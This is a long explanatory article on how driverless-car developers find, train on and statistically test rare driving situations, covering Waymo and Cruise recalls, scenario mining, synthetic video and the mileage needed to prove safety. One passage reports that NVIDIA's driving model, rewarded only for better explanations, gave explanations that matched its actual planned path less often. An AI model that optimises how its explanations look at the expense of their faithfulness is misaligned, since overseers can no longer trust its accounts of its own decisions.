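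Waymo's other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then briefly lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car had evidently recognized the signal but did not keep following it once the officer was out of view.

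A human driver knows that an officer's instruction to wait still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer. More footage of hand signals would help a car to read them, but this car also needed to remember the officer's last signal. Uber's software had a related problem in Tempe, where it stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever it reclassified the object.

Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it announced the recall. A month is too short to tell whether the repair has worked, especially since the failure happens only when an officer is directing traffic, which is uncommon, and a lorry gets in the way at the wrong moment.

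### The aftermath of a crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data for Cruise. It found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was not tracking the woman afterward, although her legs were still in view of one of the side cameras. Pulling over after a minor side impact is a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition because it clears the lane, but with a person under the car, any movement was dangerous.

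Crashes are rare, and crashes that leave someone trapped are much rarer, so a developer will have almost no recordings for training a car to respond to them. The crash may also damage or block the sensors just when they are most needed, so the car has to check its own condition. If it has just lost track of a pedestrian in front of it, it shouldn't act as if the pedestrian has gone. A rule to stay put until somebody has checked would cover many kinds of crash without an example of each, although it would leave more cars blocking the road after minor bumps.

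Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a crash of this type. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, that rate would mean roughly 2 to 20 such crashes a year.

California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company never resumed carrying passengers without a safety driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024, so no driverless record exists to show whether the repair worked.

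### The same mistake in many cars

The 13 closed-lane incidents in the spring of 2026 took place on only three days. On two of those days, one car after another made the same mistake. Similarly, in Phoenix in 2023, a second Waymo hit a pickup minutes after the first had hit it. Because the cars share their software, the next robotaxi is likely to treat the same cones in the same way, whereas a human driver may well notice cones that the previous driver missed.

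This makes a plain count of incidents hard to interpret. Incidents involving seven cars in the Bay Area on one day may all come from a single gap in the software, so fixing that gap could prevent them all. But the cluster also shows how quickly a fleet can repeat an error before anyone steps in. When one car has trouble, the fleet needs a way to warn the others within minutes, well before engineers have found the cause. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes meant to keep cars away from planned construction zones.

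Disruptions that affect many cars at once, such as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, are a separate kind of rarity. The fleet might get stuck even if each car could handle the situation on its own.

### Whether "edge case" is an excuse

School buses run every school day, roadworks close freeway lanes most nights, and police officers direct traffic after crashes and outside stadiums, so the objection to the term "edge case" that Tech Brew reported applies to all three. A new human driver who passed a stopped school bus would not be excused because their training had barely covered the situation.

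The objection is right about responsibility. The developer decided what to train on and test, so the label doesn't excuse gaps in either. Failures in common situations are less excusable than failures in floods, because anyone could have listed those situations before the service opened. Waymo could also have staged a stopped school bus before each software release, which is much easier than staging a flash flood.

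When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it responded by citing its crash record, saying that its cars had a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That record can be accurate even though the cars mishandled school buses, because a car can break a traffic law without crashing.

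Rough arithmetic shows that a crash rate would reveal little about these violations. The 12 citations that Waymo listed fell within seven weeks, when its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so there was about one per 1.2 million miles. If one violation in 1,000 ended with a car hitting a child, that would happen about once in 1.2 billion miles, which a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take nearly six years to cover. A record of 200 million miles would have about an 85% chance of containing no such crash, and its overall injury rate would then look as good as before.

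Low crash rates are therefore good evidence that the cars are safe on average but weak evidence that they are safe around school buses. A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which a car illegally drives past, compared with the same share for human drivers. Waymo probably has the data to calculate its own share. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall filing does not include a rate for Waymo's cars or for human drivers.

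## Finding rare situations and training on them

Once engineers know that a car mishandles some kind of situation, they usually need examples of it to train the car and to test the fix. They work in a loop, in which they record the fleet's driving, flag unusual clips, work out what the failures have in common, collect or generate more examples, retrain the system and check that nothing else got worse.

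Trucks carrying whole trees are a good example. From behind, the branches hide almost all of the truck, so it hardly looks like a vehicle. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *M4World* that they found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They adapted a video generator to these, produced 500 synthetic clips and added them to 50,000 real ones. A detector trained on the real clips alone found 1.0% of the tree-hauling trucks in a test set. Adding the synthetic clips raised this to 69.7% and barely changed the detector's score on ordinary objects (66.7% before, 66.8% after).

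The test set had only 99 labelled examples, and the detector went from finding one of them to finding 69. Since the trucks are so rare, the examples probably show the same few trucks over many frames. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but it might be smaller on a truck with a different load.

### Flagging clips

A single car can generate terabytes of data an hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), and most of it shows routine driving. People can't watch it all, so developers need automatic filters.

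The simplest filter is a trigger, a rule that flags a clip when some measurement crosses a threshold. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses triggers to pick three kinds of risky scene from Waymo's public recordings: those where two road users come within 0.4 seconds of colliding, where one reaches a spot less than a second after another has left it, or where a vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared. Triggers are easy to run and consistent, but they miss mistakes that involve no near-collision or abrupt movement. For example, a car that rolls smoothly past a stopped school bus might not set off any of them.

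A safety driver can catch that kind of mistake, so developers also flag the clips around takeovers. These clips include the driver's correction, which can serve as an example of what the car should have done. But some show needless takeovers by cautious drivers, and a driverless fleet doesn't produce takeover clips.

Once engineers have one interesting clip, they can search for others like it. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and clips with similar content get similar lists. The search returns the clips whose lists are closest to that of the first clip. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, Mobileye stores embeddings for whole clips, single frames and individual objects, so an engineer can look for an odd object in an otherwise ordinary scene.

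Embeddings are less suited to events that depend on exactly who moved where. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) has a language model turn a plain description into a program that checks the recorded movements, for example to tell overtaking from merely passing. For details that the movements don't show, the program uses a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text. AutoMine runs the program on real recordings and uses the output to correct the program's errors. Both kinds of search require somebody to know what to look for.

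### Scoring rarity with a language model

A vision-language model can also judge how unusual each clip is without being given a query. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to screen more than 100,000 clips recorded by Motional, a developer of driverless cars. Gemini received one front-camera frame per second of each 30-second clip, sorted the clips into types and scored them from 1 to 10.

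Apart from normal driving and "other", the types are:

- abnormal vehicle behaviour, stopped vehicles in the way, and emergency vehicles
- pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and animals
- debris, damaged or flooded road surfaces, and tight spaces such as low bridges
- roadworks, faulty or unusual signs and signals, and unusual traffic patterns
- poor visibility

| Score | What happens in the clip | Share of final dataset |
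|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving | Excluded |
| 3–4 | Something unusual is present but doesn't affect the car | Excluded |
| 5–6 | The car has to slow, yield, stop or leave more room | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | The car has to manage a raised risk, for example by braking hard or swerving into another lane | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | A collision is imminent or the hazard is highly unusual | 0.4% |

A clip scores 5 or more only if something unusual in it changes the car's behaviour. A horse that makes the car stop would count, unlike one in a field beside the road. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored at least 5 and confirmed 81.72% of them as valid. The final dataset has 20,000 clips, of which only about 80 scored 9 or 10.

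The rule keeps out harmless oddities, but it could also exclude some of the most useful clips. If the recording car failed to react to a hazard, Gemini might give the clip a low score because the car's behaviour didn't change. The experts reviewed only the clips that had passed, so their 81.72% reflects how often Gemini raised a false alarm but not how many rare events it missed.

Gemini's impression of what is rare may also differ from what is rare in a developer's own data, which is what matters under Koopman's definition of an edge case. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) instead counts how often things appear. A language model lists the elements in written descriptions of the scenes, and each element gets a score based on inverse document frequency, which in its usual form is:

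rarity = log(number of scenes ÷ number of scenes with the element)

With base-10 logarithms, an element found in half of all scenes scores 0.3, and one found in 1 in 1,000 scenes scores 3. Counting single elements can miss unusual combinations, such as a pickup being towed backwards.

Even datasets of rare driving situations may contain few of the rarest ones. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) has 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours, of situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of driving time, a situation just under the limit would take up about one second of every hour. That is far more common than a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles.

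### Scenario boosting

Finding rare clips doesn't help much if ordinary ones far outnumber them in training. As with the motorcyclist lying in the road, a failure that occurs with probability *p* adds only *p* times its loss to the average loss. Suppose the loss is 0.01 in ordinary driving and 1 in a scene that makes up one example in a million. Eliminating the rare failure would lower the average by 0.000001, while a 1% improvement in ordinary driving would lower it by 0.0001, or 100 times as much.

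Mobileye's answer is a training method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call scenario boosting. Its objective is:

min over θ of [ max over s of (average loss on variations of s) ]

Here *s* is a named scenario, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and θ stands for the driving model's parameters. The maximum picks the scenario the model handles worst, however rare it is, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss there.

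Scenario boosting is based on boosting, an older method that gives more weight to examples a model gets wrong. Boosting works badly with driving data because a mislabelled image keeps counting as an error, so training keeps giving it more weight. In scenario boosting, one wrong label has little effect because the loss is an average over many variations.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Meteor, a software agent that chooses scenarios for training. Meteor examines a failure, proposes a cause and tests whether the failure is reproducible. In one example, it suggested that the model needed a person's head, torso and legs to be visible, and gave too little weight to people who were partly hidden. It then searched Mobileye's recordings with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and ran the model on the results. If the loss on these clips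 is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends the clips to training. If there are too few real clips, a second tool, Genario, generates synthetic ones with different weather, lighting and object positions.

All of this is the company's own account, and it includes no measured results. Mobileye doesn't give failure rates from before and after training, or compare Meteor's clips with the same number chosen at random.

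Meteor's test may also accept the wrong explanation. Partly hidden people are hard for any detector, so a high loss on those clips doesn't prove that missing legs are the cause. A better test would compare these people with others who are just as far away and just as poorly lit but whose legs are visible. An agent that tests thousands of explanations will accept some by chance unless its threshold accounts for the number of tests.

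Mobileye deliberately ignores failures that don't recur, but in Koopman's case of 100,000 different surprises, nearly every failure would look like a one-off. The method can still work if many surprises share a cause. For example, Meteor suggested that the model gave too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road, an explanation that would cover many kinds of debris.

Some independent evidence supports training against the worst case. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* alternates between training a driving system and training a simulated road user to find realistic movements that the system handles badly. In simulation, this cut the crash rates of two planners from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%. In risky scenes from real recordings, driving systems trained this way had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 90% for systems trained only on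 replayed traffic.

However, always choosing the most damaging attack gave worse results than sampling from a range of attacks, probably because it overwhelmed the driving system early in training. The strict maximum in Mobileye's formula might cause the same problem. The experiments also left out camera images, so they don't test whether a car would recognise a rare object.

### Training on generated video

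Generated video has helped by very different amounts. *OpenLongTail* (2026) takes footage of rare events and generates the matching views from a car's other cameras. Training on the results raised driving models' average score from 0.534 to 0.748 on 53 rare events in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes for closed-loop tests. Training on real footage from all the cameras raised it to 0.764, so the generated views gave about 93% of the benefit of the real ones.

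*Drive&Gen* (2025) found a much smaller gain. Its synthetic videos kept the layout and correct path of real drives, and adding them to the training data cut a planner's average error over five seconds by about 3%, from 0.7548 to 0.7333. The improvement was clearer in rain. The overall gain was probably smaller because generated clips help most when the real data contain almost no similar examples, as with the tree-hauling trucks.

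Generated scenes can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues had a vision-language model compare objects in their videos with the pictures they were meant to match. It classified 62.7% as the same object, compared with 87.0% for real footage. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) list drift and invented content among the problems of longer generated scenes, and warn that more realistic-looking video doesn't necessarily lead to safer driving. For example, a convincing generated video could show a car driving through floodwater that would really sweep it away, and so teach a driverless car to do the same.

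Engineers can avoid some of these errors by finding real footage from outside their own fleets. Ghosh and colleagues built their roadworks scenes from dashcam videos because test fleets cover few cities. They matched each video with Google Street View images to work out distances, then replayed the original drive in a simulator. The drivers had completed their routes without incident, so a poor score for the replayed drive suggested a mistake in the reconstruction. Of the 4,244 scenes, 2,201 passed.

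### Models that reason in language

Some developers hope that a car that reasons about what it sees will need fewer examples. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation linking something in the scene to a driving decision, then plans a path. NVIDIA trained the model to do this on 700,000 video segments with explanations attached.

On difficult scenes, the model's error over six seconds was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for a version that only planned paths. This was an improvement of about 12%, compared with 5% on more ordinary scenes. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the rate at which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but that change is well within the margin of error. The car still averaged only half a kilometre between such events, although NVIDIA had chosen the scenarios to be hard.

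The explanations aren't always a reliable guide to what the car will do. They sometimes included causes that weren't in the scene. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for better explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the planned path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for consistency between the explanation and the path raised that share to 85%.

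Huang and colleagues found that the benefit may come from training on explanations rather than from producing them while driving. Training on their reasoning labels raised a model's planning score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, even though the model produced no written reasoning during the test. In a separate comparison, a version that reasoned before planning scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds, while a version that planned without reasoning first scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds. At 31 mph, a car travels about 21 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. These scores come from an open-loop test, so closed-loop results might differ.

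Newer models reason more selectively. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, which writes explanations only when needed and plans a path within 160 to 190 milliseconds. NVIDIA reports that training the model in simulation, with rewards for good driving, improved its performance by 48.9%. This kind of training can teach a model to recover from its own mistakes.

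A model can do well in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, without reasoning in language. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a small model that uses only a front camera and has no language component. It trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public data and outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the simulator.

### Side effects and bad habits

Training on rare clips can make a car worse in other situations, because the same parameters control all of its driving. Huang and colleagues tested a model trained on their difficult clips against a benchmark of more ordinary driving. It scored 72.73, while a model trained on the benchmark's own data scored 81.95. Differences in the sensors may explain part of the gap. Developers reduce this problem by mixing rare and ordinary clips, as NVIDIA did when it trained Alpamayo-R1 on its hardest examples.

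Engineers also have to test more than the new version's average performance, because a fix for tree-hauling trucks could ruin the detection of some other rare vehicle without changing the average score. They therefore need a separate test for each kind of failure they have already fixed. Waymo's school-bus problem, which began with a software update, is the kind of side effect these tests should catch.

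Bad habits are especially hard to remove from end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into a driving path. Cars mostly keep their speed, so a network that receives the car's current speed can learn to maintain it. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a network may also decide when to stop or go by copying surrounding drivers, which would usually work but would fail when those drivers are illegally passing a school bus.

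Waymo could repair its first school-bus fault by changing which of two features took priority. An end-to-end network has no such priority setting to change, and adding a few clips of the rare case may not help because the common clips keep reinforcing the old behavior. KE:SAI changed the order of training instead. Its network first learned to interpret images without knowing its speed, then learned to drive, and only later received points marking the route ahead. KE:SAI withheld those points from 75% of the examples so that the network couldn't rely on them. With the same amount of computing, this worked better than supplying the route points from the start of driving training. But the engineers already knew which shortcuts to prevent, and a developer who discovers a new one late may have to repeat much of the training and testing.

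## How many miles it takes to prove a failure rate

A developer who has retrained a car on rare situations still has to show that its failure rate meets the target. The most direct way is to drive the car on public roads and count the failures, but this takes more miles when failures are rarer.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet causes λ deaths per mile, and each mile carries the same independent risk. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is:

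(1 − λ)^n ≈ e^(−λn)

If the fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, a high death rate is unlikely, because it would probably have produced at least one. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot rule out:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to safety*, applied it to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, the distance falls to 252 million miles. The distance also depends on the confidence level. At the 2013 rate, it would be 64 million miles for 50% confidence, which the car industry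 sometimes accepts for components, and 422 million miles for 99%.

The 95% means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a fleet with a clean record has a 95% chance of being safe enough. Many good fleets would fail too. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A test that allows one death needs 435 million miles.

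### Estimating a rate and proving an improvement

A clean record only puts an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, a developer has to observe some deaths. If a fleet has *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √x, or 1.96 ÷ √x as a share of the count. For a margin of 20%:

x = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At the human rate of 2013, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

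Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even longer if the difference is small. Let *H* be the human rate and *A* the fleet's true improvement, so that *A* is 0.2 for a fleet that is 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock's formula is equivalent to:

n = (1 − A) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (A² × H)

In the formula, 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and 0.842 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real improvement, at 80%. For a 20% improvement, the formula gives 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but then a fleet that really was 20% safer would fail the test half the time.

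| What the developer has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A true 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

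The times are for a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night all year at an average of 25 mph, which comes to 21.9 million miles a year. The mileage is much lower for injuries because they are about 71 times as common as deaths. Dividing 275 million by 71 gives the 3.9 million miles in the first row.

Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove because the formula divides by *A* squared. A 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles to prove, while a 50% improvement would take about 1.1 billion. But the formula becomes unreliable for large improvements because it uses an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than 30 failures, and a fleet that was 50% safer would have only about six deaths in 1.1 billion miles. An exact calculation gives 1.8 billion miles for a 50% improvement and 580 million for an 80% improvement.

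Developers can therefore prove a large reduction in a common outcome quite quickly. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. If that benchmark were the national rate of about 1.4 per million miles, human drivers would have had seven or eight such crashes over the same distance, and an 86% reduction would leave one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have less than a 1% chance of doing so well.

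### Objections to the RAND figures

Kalra and Paddock kept the same figures in the journal version of their study later in 2016. There appears to be no published correction, but critics have questioned the study's inputs and assumptions.

The website Driverless Future objected that "Driving to Safety" should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because the number of people who die in a crash depends on much besides the driving. Using fatal crashes in 2015, it calculated that a fleet would need 291 million miles instead of 275 million. The objection is correct, but the fairest comparison for a fleet is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes. US vehicles are involved in a fatal crash once every 59 million miles on average, so the rule of three gives about 177 million miles.

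Another objection is that 100 cars is an arbitrarily small fleet. In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, accepted the 8.8 billion miles but called the 400 years "just silly". He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to decide whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Aviation regulators have a similar problem. Most airliners have been safe, but before regulators certify a new type, they have to judge whether it is one of the rare dangerous ones.

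Fleets have since grown enough to make some of these distances practical. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it would still need about 55 years to prove a 20% improvement in the death rate, and it could accumulate miles that fast only after somebody had decided to let it operate.

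Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's early self-driving project, argues in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (Brad Ideas) that this decision needs weaker proof. He proposes showing that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, then releasing it and withdrawing it if its record is bad. He compares this to licensing teenagers, who get a licence after a basic test and lose it only if they drive badly. By the rule of three, 27.5 million miles without a death would rule out a death rate ten times that of human drivers. This test is much more practical, but a fleet that really was ten times as dangerous would kill about three people on average over that distance.

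### What breaks the calculation

All of these figures assume that the car stays the same while it drives the required miles. In practice, developers keep changing the software, and Templeton expects no version to stay fixed for hundreds of millions of miles until fleets are truly massive. For example, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses data that include 648 crashes Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026, over roughly 116 million miles in four cities. The cars used three software versions, so each version averaged less than 39 million miles.

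Adding up the miles of all versions is reasonable only if no update made the car worse. But an update in August 2025 gave Waymo's cars a school-bus fault. The faulty software was in wide use for about 18 million miles. If a version drives that far without a death, the rule of three excludes only death rates above 17 per 100 million miles, or 14 times the human rate in 2024.

Developers who try to get around this by extrapolating from a steady fall in disengagements could misjudge a car's safety. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted several models of such trends to 51 months of Waymo's data and found that they could help to plan further testing. But in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the same group warns against using them to judge safety,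 because the latest update may break the trend and the model can't reflect the change until the next failure. Disengagements can also become less frequent because safety drivers have come to trust the car too much.

Test miles may also come from easier places than the ones where the car will operate. In the same data, Waymo had about 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.0 in San Francisco. As with disengagement rates, a company could therefore improve its average by driving more of its miles in the easier city. The mileage behind these rates is an estimate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not miles.

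Failures may not be independent either, because cars with the same software can repeat a mistake, as seven Waymos did at a closed freeway lane in May 2026. If a fleet's deaths came in groups of five, each group with a single cause, there would be a fifth as many independent events. The developer would need about 1.4 billion miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to reach the same confidence.

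A fleet's injury rate takes much less time to measure than its death rate and is useful evidence in its own right, but a developer can't use the human ratio of injury crashes to fatal ones to work out the death rate. Human drivers have about 46 police-reported injury crashes for every fatal one, and a driverless fleet may have a different ratio because it makes different mistakes. If it had 80% fewer injury crashes but each was five times as likely to kill someone, its rate of fatal crashes would equal the human rate. The ratio can also differ in the fleet's favour. Waymo reports a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries and an 82% reduction in injury crashes overall.

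Records that don't distinguish between kinds of failure cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether to step in when a planned manoeuvre looks unsafe. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. They found that if the log records only that the software was wrong, even an analysis meant to be cautious can dangerously overstate the software's safety.

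### What the miles would cost

With safety drivers, the cost of test mileage is roughly:

cost per mile = hourly cost of the safety driver ÷ average speed + cost of the car per mile

If a safety driver costs $40 an hour including overheads, the car averages 25 mph, and the car's hardware, sensors, energy and maintenance cost $1 a mile, then the total is $2.60 a mile. These inputs are round numbers for illustration, not figures from any company's accounts.

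| Test | Miles | Safety-driver hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injuries, to match the human injury rate | 3.9 million | 156,000 | $10 million |
| No deaths, to match the human death rate | 275 million | 11 million | $715 million |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 352 million | $23 billion |
| 20% fewer deaths, with 80% power | 11 billion | 454 million | $29 billion |

The second test would take 11 million hours, or a year's work for 5,500 people at 2,000 hours each. Putting a second person in every car would raise the test's cost to about $1.2 billion. A large company could afford that once, but not for every software update.

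Testing with safety drivers would also provide weaker evidence than the table suggests, because engineers would still have to work out which of the drivers' takeovers had prevented a crash. Driverless miles avoid this problem and bring in fares, but passengers and other road users bear the risk while the developer collects the evidence. Strigini lists the ethics of shifting risk between present and future users as a question still to be discussed.

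### Adding road miles to earlier evidence

The rule of three uses only the miles driven. Strigini, who works on software reliability at City St George's, University of London, thinks this is unrealistic because nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to expect it to be safe. He and his colleagues use Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of confidence based on earlier evidence (the prior) and updates it as results come in.

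A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate, but engineers rarely have grounds for such detail. With few or no deaths to count, a convenient guess can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them.

In their main example, the developer aims for a car 100 times as safe as the human drivers of 2013 and has confidence θ, before any road testing, that it has succeeded. If it has not, the worst case for the calculation is a car only just more dangerous than a human driver, because a clean record does least to rule that out. The number of death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that the car at least matches human drivers is then:

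n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Here *p* is the human death rate, ε is the target rate, and 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times as safe | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

A 90% prior therefore cuts RAND's 275 million miles by three quarters, while a prior close to 50% leaves the requirement about the same and a 10% prior makes it much larger. But a developer who starts at 90% needs the road test to raise its confidence by only five percentage points, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

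Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the confidence needed before road testing could come from a separate safety system that monitors the main software and can stop the car. Such a system might be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. But the target in this example is one death per 9 billion miles, and being 90% sure of meeting it before road testing is a very strong claim. Zhao and colleagues accept that more research is needed on how to justify such strong priors. Strigini and Bev Littlewood raised the same difficulty about aircraft software in 1993. They found that the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to a claim of one accident per billion hours, and that the other evidence was too weak to support it.

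The method also can't support any claim stricter than the developer's original target, however far the car drives. And a single death can cancel the advantage of a strong prior. With the 90% prior, the formula for one death requires about 1.6 billion miles to show that the car matches human drivers, compared with 435 million under the classical method. Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.88 billion miles for a stricter limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles.

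The increase is so large because the example allows the car's true rate to be as low as one death per quadrillion miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so in the worst case a death is strong evidence that the car isn't that safe. Raising the lowest possible rate a thousandfold reduces the 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million.

Updating a car's software or moving it to a new city can add many miles to the requirement. Suppose a car with the 90% prior has driven its 69 million death-free miles, and the developer then updates its software. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million more. The last figure is larger than the original requirement because the old version's miles can't remove the 20% doubt about the new one. The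 same numbers apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops this approach further and points out that miles driven in autumn and winter may not represent driving in spring and summer. The calculation can show how many extra miles a given degree of doubt requires, but engineers have to find the evidence that an update or a new city is no more dangerous.

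A more modest use of the method is to decide how far a fleet may safely drive next. In what Popov and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping", a developer expands a service in stages and uses the safe driving so far to limit the risk of the next stage. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car meets the 100-times target and knows nothing about how dangerous it might be if it doesn't. Before any driving, the assessor can guarantee only about a 90% chance of no death in the next million miles. After 10 million miles without a death, that guaranteed minimum rises to about 99.6%. This gives the developer a reason to start small and expand only as safe miles accumulate, though it falls far short of proving that the car matches human drivers.

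## Testing in simulation and with scenario libraries

A developer who wants strong evidence before a large road test has to gather most of it off public roads. On closed tracks and in simulators, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like without putting the public at risk. These tests show how a car behaves in a given situation. To turn the results into a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often each situation arises.

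### Staged tests and replayed takeovers

In a track test, staff act out a situation and vary it. Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) describes a team that invented strange events, such as a person springing out of a portable toilet at the roadside. The team varied how fast the person emerged and where the car was, then simulated hundreds or thousands of further variations, such as ones with taller or shorter pedestrians.

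Track tests use real sensors, tyres and brakes, but they are slow to set up and can be dangerous. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes rehearsals in which only one participant moves at a time, and mannequins that replace people in the riskiest tests. Waymo also records the sensor data from these sessions and changes the other vehicles' positions or speeds in a simulator, which can turn a safe drive on the track into a simulated near-collision.

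Engineers can do the same with logs, the recordings of ordinary drives. One important use is to work out what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, set out Waymo's method:

1. Start a simulation from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and run the software that the car was using that day.
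2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step matters because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

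Waymo applied the method to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it in 2019 with safety drivers. There were 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, and none was severe enough to threaten a life. In eight cases an airbag deployed or would have been expected to. Five of those eight were simulated, so a count of actual collisions would have missed most of the serious cases.

The method also estimates the share of takeovers that prevented a collision, which a disengagement count alone cannot show. Fewer than one in 1,000 led to a simulated contact. With 29 such contacts, there must have been at least 29,000 takeovers, or about one every 210 miles. That is much more frequent than the rates Waymo reported to California because Schwall and colleagues counted every time the system was switched off, for any reason.

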